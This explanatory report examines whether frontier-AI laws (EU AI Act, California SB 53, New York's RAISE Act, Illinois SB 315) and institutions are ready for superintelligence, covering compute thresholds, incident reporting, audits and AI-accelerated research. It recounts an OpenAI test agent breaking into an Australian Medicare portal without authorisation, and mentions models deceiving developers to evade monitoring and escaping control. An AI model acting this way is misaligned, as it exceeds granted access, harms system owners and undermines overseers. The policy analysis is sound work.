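# Are existing laws and democratic institutions prepared for artificial superintelligence and its power demands?

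## What being prepared would mean

Artificial superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreement that such a system exists or soon will, but several companies are openly trying to build one, and in the autumn of 2026 some of their leaders began telling the public that it was close. If they are right, legislatures, regulators and courts will have to respond with the laws, staff and powers they have when it arrives, and power grids will have to supply its electricity.

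### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which used it for a mind of any kind that is far better than people across practically the whole range of thinking. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, gives a definition closer to lawyers' work, describing AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and in economically valuable activities. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on computers or other systems. Kolt expects such agents to become subjects of law in practice, because their conduct will either comply with the rules or break them. He also expects them to use contracts and courts for their own tasks, and in time to help write, interpret and enforce the law.

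Neither definition includes a test that a court could apply. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called superintelligence AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", but Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026) notes that the idea remains hypothetical and has no agreed technical threshold. Elon Musk nevertheless announced on 22 November 2026 that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reported. A law written to take effect when superintelligence arrives would therefore invite lawsuits over whether that had happened.

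Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but not necessarily by the wide margin Bostrom had in mind for superintelligence. "Power demands" here means demand for electricity and computing. Political power is a separate issue, since control of a superintelligent system could also upset the balance between a government, its courts and its voters.

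### How a frontier model comes into use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer first pretrains it on an enormous body of text and other data, using a large cluster of chips to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that data well. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks, software or people score the attempts, and further adjustments to the weights make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, which is why models have improved fastest at coding and mathematics.

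The developer's own staff can then start using the model, often long before the public hears of it. Lawyers and researchers call this stage internal deployment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes three unreleased models at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. The developer may later release a model by selling access over the internet or by publishing the weights so that others can run it themselves.

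A developer or customer turns a model into an agent by wrapping it in a program that carries out the model's instructions. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program performs the action and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. Each repetition uses compute, the computing work that trains or runs a model, and therefore electricity. A model keeps consuming both for as long as people use it.

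### What the models of late 2026 can do

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. It rates a model by its "time horizon", the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series of time horizons in round numbers.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
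|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The recent doubling time is about four months. The last value is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving METR little basis for setting an upper bound.

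METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continues for some capabilities, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and co-author of the sceptical essay "AI as Normal Technology", said the shortfall on open-ended work did not surprise him.

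On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework.

The most important figures for timing are those on AI's role in AI research. If models speed up the work of producing better models, each improvement could speed up the next. When AI systems do that research, it is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A large share of the work need not mean a large gain in speed. In its risk report that same month, Anthropic still estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two, meaning that a year yielded less than two years' progress at the earlier pace.

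That finding now looks outdated. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's judgement that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and its rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's previous public estimate was 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, so anyone who watched only the public products would have seen slower progress.

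The 1.9 figure is uncertain because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those quick polls as very weak evidence. Outsiders also cannot check the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

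Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for a twofold speed-up from AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on what the company expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The earlier statement that AI had produced no sustained twofold speed-up no longer describes the company's position, and the public has very little evidence to test the new claim.

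### The dispute over timing

The developers give the earliest dates. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors without people but may soon be able to, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A week earlier, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further, writing that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will strongly affect what follows, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He argued that the remaining gaps are "no longer intelligence" but specialist know-how, plumbing and experimentation.

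Wang's main evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced on 20 November that he had found the proof with Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* (2026) reports that the proof has passed several computer checks, and that *Scientific American* found independent mathematicians who think it almost certainly valid; Common Dreams called it unverified. Even a correct proof would be a major success in the field where answers are easiest to check, and would show little about AI's ability to do practical work such as plumbing.

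*AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the best-known timetable, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far exceeds human ability within a few years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR's November result puts AI progress several months ahead of that scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he adds that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

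The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such charts mislead. He compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models manage far shorter tasks than the METR trend implies. The length of task that OpenAI's models could handle in real internal work, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Naam concedes that he has little comparable data from Anthropic, which is where METR found the acceleration. He and Wang see much the same remaining difficulty, the messiness of real work, but disagree about how long it will take to overcome.

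The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reports much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. This is later than the laboratories' dates partly because the survey defined AGI as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a company could automate its own research long before that. The experts also answered in April and May, before METR's work at Anthropic.

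James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects that the whole conversation about superintelligence serves the people who sell AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in Noema magazine in December 2025, he argues that such talk presents AI's builders as humanity's reluctant guardians, justifies their investment, and draws regulators away from workplace surveillance and biased algorithms towards imagined systems. He points out that human-level AI has stayed "a couple of decades" away since the middle of the last century, close enough to attract money and far enough off to postpone accountability.

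O'Sullivan is right about the incentives. Wang, Musk and Amodei all run or help to run companies that gain when people believe their products are historic, and Anthropic had just gone public. When Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on self-improving AI, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that such rules would let incumbents keep out new competitors. But a self-serving forecast can still be true. O'Sullivan's argument is stronger as a reason not to take the companies' word for it, which the public often has to do, as with METR's redacted report.

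### Lead time against arrival

Institutions can prepare without knowing exactly when they will be needed, but the range of possible dates matters. Let L be the time an institution needs before it can do its job, and T the time until an AI system makes that job necessary. The institution is ready if L is shorter than T. Since T is unknown, preparedness is the probability that T is longer than L.

If a new agency needs four years to obtain its statute, budget and competent staff, and work begins in December 2026, it would open at the end of 2030. That is nearly two decades before the Forecasting Research Institute's median date but almost three years after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Planning on the median alone would be a mistake, because half of the probability lies before it and the median doesn't show how much of that half falls before 2030.

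L starts before anyone drafts a bill, because someone has to notice the problem first. In October, Anthropic warned investors in a filing that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after the event, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Benchmarks measure models whose research is already finished, so a regulator who waits for a published trend adds that delay to its own, and the legislature's debates add more. If a statute takes two years from proposal to force, METR's recent rate implies six doublings in that time. That is a factor of 64, which would raise a time horizon of 12 hours to 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks. The trend may not hold, and Naam's data suggest that real work lags well behind it, but a drafter would be unwise to write a law only for the models that exist at the time.

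There are two ways to improve the odds. One is to shorten L by giving officials standing powers, which they can use without a new vote. The other is to lengthen T by slowing development. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier in research on its successors, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also described a six-week delay to his next model's pretraining as "very substantial", since leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, but Congress seldom passes laws within weeks.

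Lawmakers who prepare early may write rules for a superintelligence that is never built, or neglect the harms that O'Sullivan lists. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to accelerate research could force a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, and that people cannot always leave those decisions to later, smarter systems. Their argument is strongest for measures that would be worth having even without superintelligence.

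### The yardstick

Preparedness breaks down into seven jobs, and an institution can be good at one and hopeless at the next.

- Cover the system. The law's definitions have to catch the models that could do the harm, including those that a developer runs only inside the company.
- See it. Officials need to learn what a model can do and what has gone wrong with it, from evidence that they can check, while there is still time to act.
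- Stop it. Some authority must have both the legal power and the practical means to halt a training run, a release or an agent at work.
- Assign responsibility. When an agent causes damage, a court has to be able to find a person or company that answers for it.
- Keep pace. Legislatures and regulators must be able to revise a rule before the technology has made it useless.
- Preserve checks on power. Courts, elected bodies and voters must still be able to restrain whoever controls the most capable systems, the government included.
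- Supply the electricity, on terms the public accepts. That covers power stations and lines, the bills that pay for them, and the consent of the places where the data centres go.

These jobs have different deadlines. Existing models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, as the Associated Press noted in a report carried by WPXI, so seeing, stopping and assigning responsibility cannot wait for superintelligence. Public patience is also limited. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast.

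## Which AI systems the law covers

A legal duty to test a model or report an accident applies only if the law covers that model. The European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, start from training compute when they define the models they regulate. Each sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations, such as an addition or a multiplication).

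### The four definitions

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally falls into the lower tier, which carries documentation duties, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", according to Article 51 in the European Commission's online text, and it is legally presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

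A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria are in Annex XIII to the Act and include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). The Commission can also consider how many users a model has, how autonomously it works and which tools it can access.

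California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has a simpler test. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The same number appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025). California has no equivalent of the Commission's designation, so the law doesn't cover a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, regardless of its capabilities.

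A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a model when releasing it. Only large ones must also write and follow a safety framework and deal with the risks of using their models internally.

California's definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what the large developers have to look for. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

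- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

Lawful activity of the federal government and harms that build up slowly do not count. An agent that stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies would do $2 billion of damage, but a court would first have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or 2,000.

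Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original applied to companies that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead uses California's compute threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

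Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
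|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP, open to challenge | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Revenue test for the fuller duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Harm in view | Risks specific to high-impact capabilities | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
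| Use inside the company | Largely outside the Act | Covered for large developers | Covered for large developers | Covered for large developers |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework from 2028 |

A company that meets one state's definition therefore knows whether the other two states' laws cover it. But if 10^26 is the wrong number, all three definitions are wrong.

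### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change each parameter takes about four more.

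Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly ten times the EU threshold but 4% below California's, so the model would be classed as having systemic risk under EU law but would not count as a frontier model under California law. The total also depends on the model's design. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and N then counts only those parameters. If a tenth of the 400 billion parameters were active at a time, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold as well.

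The laws also differ on which compute counts toward the threshold. The three states count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In the example, reinforcement learning that used a little over 4% as much compute as the original run would put the model past 10^26. Under Recital 111, in the European Commission's text, the EU also counts compute used before training, including compute used to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model). The state laws do not mention synthetic data, so people could disagree about whether they cover a model whose developer used a lot of compute to generate it.

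A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before buying any computing time. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip of 2023 managed in training. A cluster of 25,000 such chips would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. Developers plan and budget for a run of that size before starting it. The AI Act relies on this planning. Under its recitals, providers are expected to know before training ends that they will cross the threshold, as Pinsent Masons points out. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

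### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a developer can match a model that took C FLOP to train with C/g^t FLOP t years later. The table shows the results for the 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP model.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until below 10^25 |
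|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

After two years at the threefold rate, an equally capable model would still be just above the EU threshold, but at the sixfold rate it would be far below both thresholds.

Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from under twofold to about fivefold. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that it halved every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In January 2025, Amodei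 guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. Sixfold is therefore faster than these estimates support, but they predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. METR measured benchmark scores, not efficiency, so its result makes a higher rate plausible but does not establish one.

Efficient models can fall below the threshold, while growing training budgets push more and more ordinary models above it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023.

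Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. The recital defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The threshold should therefore rise as the frontier advances, since a model that led the field in 2023 no longer does. The American definition of catastrophic risk does not depend on how a model compares with others. Instructions for a biological weapon remain just as dangerous when newer models could write better ones, so a threshold meant to prevent 50 deaths should fall as training becomes more efficient. Lowering it would bring many small developers under the law, and California's legislators chose not to. They wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be necessary.

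The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, without a new statute. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Under SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, a Frontier Model Division would have set the compute figure itself from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

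### Abilities that training compute does not measure

A model can also become more capable after training. Developers now let models work through a problem at length before answering, and more computing at that stage often gives better answers. None of the four thresholds includes this computing, and adding it would hardly help because the amounts are small compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A thousand agents can do things that one cannot, but if they were built on the 400-billion-parameter model and each processed ten million tokens, together they would use about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what the model's training took.

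The laws also treat each model separately. Kolt describes a start-up whose founder hands its market research, product prototype and investor forecasts to three agents without supervising them. Each agent could break a different law. If agents like these ran on models from several developers, with some models under the threshold, no developer would have had to consider what the agents might do together. The founder would have no duties under the frontier laws, which apply to those who train models.

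Distillation is a bigger problem because it is already a common way to make a cheap model. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Training a student model with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take only 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under every threshold except the EU's lowest. The original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment removed that clause, and neither California nor Illinois has one.

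Under the European Commission's guidelines, a smaller variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did. This rule applies only to the lower tier of the EU's AI Act, and the Commission would probably have to designate a distilled model to put it under the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation of the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

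Someone who downloads a published model and retrains it can escape the state laws too. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A small company that uses 10^23 FLOP to remove the safeguards from another firm's frontier model falls below it. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning and would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered one with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would still have missed most cases of safeguard removal, which takes far less compute.

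### Models that never leave the company

If AI speeds up AI research, companies will use their most capable systems only internally for the first months, and perhaps never release them. Anthropic's three unreleased models are an early example.

The EU deals with this stage least well. The AI Act regulates models that a provider places on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A model used for a year to design its successor is being used for research and development. The Act's recital 97 makes the position less clear, because one sentence exempts models used in purely internal processes and the next says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to their obligations. Recitals guide judges but create no duties, so a developer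 that used its best model only internally would have a good argument that most of the Act did not apply. The Commission might still learn of the model through the notification rule, but it would have little power over how the company used it.

The three state laws do more to cover models used only inside a company. A company must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. But the laws' definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model's development, storage and use. A large developer's framework must address the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that the model might get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier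 model in the state. The statement identifies the company's owners and contacts but need not describe the model.

All of these internal duties depend on the revenue test, which is a serious flaw. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars, train a model with 10^27 FLOP, sell nothing and use the model only to build a better one. With no revenue and no large affiliate, it would not count as a large frontier developer. It would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework or have to report to the state on its internal use. New York's original spending test would have covered it.

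### Compute, capability or company

Despite these gaps, compute has practical advantages as a first test. SB 53 lists what the Department of Technology should look for in a definition: developers should be able to tell early whether it covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three counts. Developers know it before the model exists, and outsiders can check it against chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity use. It also spares thousands of small firms from proving that their products are harmless. Its weakness is that it measures the resources used to train a model, while legislators care about what the model can do. The AI Act reflects this limitation in a recital that describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability.

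A capability test would measure the danger directly, so it would cover an efficient or distilled model that could help make a weapon, even if the model cost little to train. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and even once it exists, the results may come late. According to the same recital, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market. METR had trouble putting an upper bound on Claude Opus 4.6's abilities, even with some of the best tests available. A regulator would also have to defend its measurements in court against a developer that knows the model far better. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would face the same difficulty.

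The third option is to regulate the company. Once a developer's spending on AI passed a threshold, its legal duties would cover everything it built, including distilled models, groups of agents and systems it never released. Spending is a better trigger than revenue because a company can build dangerous systems before it sells anything. A company-based rule would still miss small firms that modify someone else's model, so it could not replace a test of the model itself.

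The first superintelligent system would probably come from a rich company using far more than 10^26 FLOP, so it would very likely meet today's thresholds. Versions that need less compute could follow within a year or two, and they are much less likely to meet them. The EU's power to designate models is the best existing tool for covering these later versions, and the American states have better rules for models that stay inside the company, but none of the four laws has both. Designation also depends on officials finding out that a model below the threshold is dangerous, which its developer will usually know first.

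## How governments learn what developers are doing

Governments get most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. Statutes require companies to disclose some of this information, and the rest comes from voluntary commitments, outside testers and employees who speak up. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it 83 days later from an OpenAI email.

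### What developers must publish and report

The three American state laws first require each developer to write its own document. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards it will apply. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

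California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does a little more to prevent this by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

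Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. That is slow for a field in which Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models between July and October. In California a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" itself, but in New York the state has to agree to it.

An incident report is a notice to a public authority that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The state laws cover few near misses. All three require a report of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

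- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the weights of the most capable model in the United States without triggering a report under these laws, as long as nobody was hurt.

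The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories also give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model. Providers that refuse to sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

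| | Deadline for an incident report | Recipient | Outside scrutiny | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Developer describes its own approach | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Developer describes its own approach | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
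| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | External evaluation in most cases under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

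The American fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, so California's maximum fine for one violation would pay for about two days of that review. In the EU, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million.

The state laws' civil penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large frontier developers, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would have to report incidents but would face no fine under these laws for failing to do so.

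### Audits and whistleblowers

According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, auditors must get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read it on its premises and can bar them from taking notes or making copies.

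The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. This is useful because outsiders have rarely been able to check whether a company follows its own framework. But the audit tests compliance, so a developer with a weak framework and a dangerous model could still pass. The developer must publish the report within 30 days with "appropriate redactions". The copy it sends to the state is also redacted, so state officials may know less than the auditor the company hired.

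California chose to prepare a supply of AI auditors before requiring audits. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), concerns "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems, but does not require developers to use them. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets rules for these bodies' expertise, methods and independence.

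The second law, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. The 2025 version of the bill defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under that definition, the registry would have little to do with frontier models for now, because SB 53 requires no audits.

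Employees can reveal what audits miss. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who tells the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

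This protection is strong but covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a training team who notices an agent attacking a website may not qualify and may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and offers much weaker cover if the danger breaks no law. Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee, and New York's final act has neither whistleblower protection nor third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

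### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began when OpenAI, in an internal test, asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got the server to carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created a small test file. This happened on 18 June San Francisco time, early in the morning of 19 June in Australia.

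OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government was also investigating why its own systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

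SB 53 was in force at the time. If the breach was a critical safety incident and 12 August counts as the date of discovery, a report would have been due by 27 August. But the breach probably didn't qualify. Nobody was hurt, nobody stole any weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception is the closest fit, but it concerns models that deceive their own developer, and the published accounts describe an agent that exploited a flaw in someone else's server. OpenAI might have mentioned the breach to California in its confidential summary on internal use.

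The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027. Even if they had been in force, their 72-hour deadline of 15 August would have made no difference, because both states use California's definition of an incident.

The EU code provides the best argument for a duty to report, because it counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches. The five-day deadline would have fallen on 17 August. OpenAI could have answered that the breach was not serious (Services Australia itself first rated the impact as low) and that the Act barely applies to models outside the EU market. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, but the case for a report would be stronger if it ran on a version of a model already on sale in Europe.

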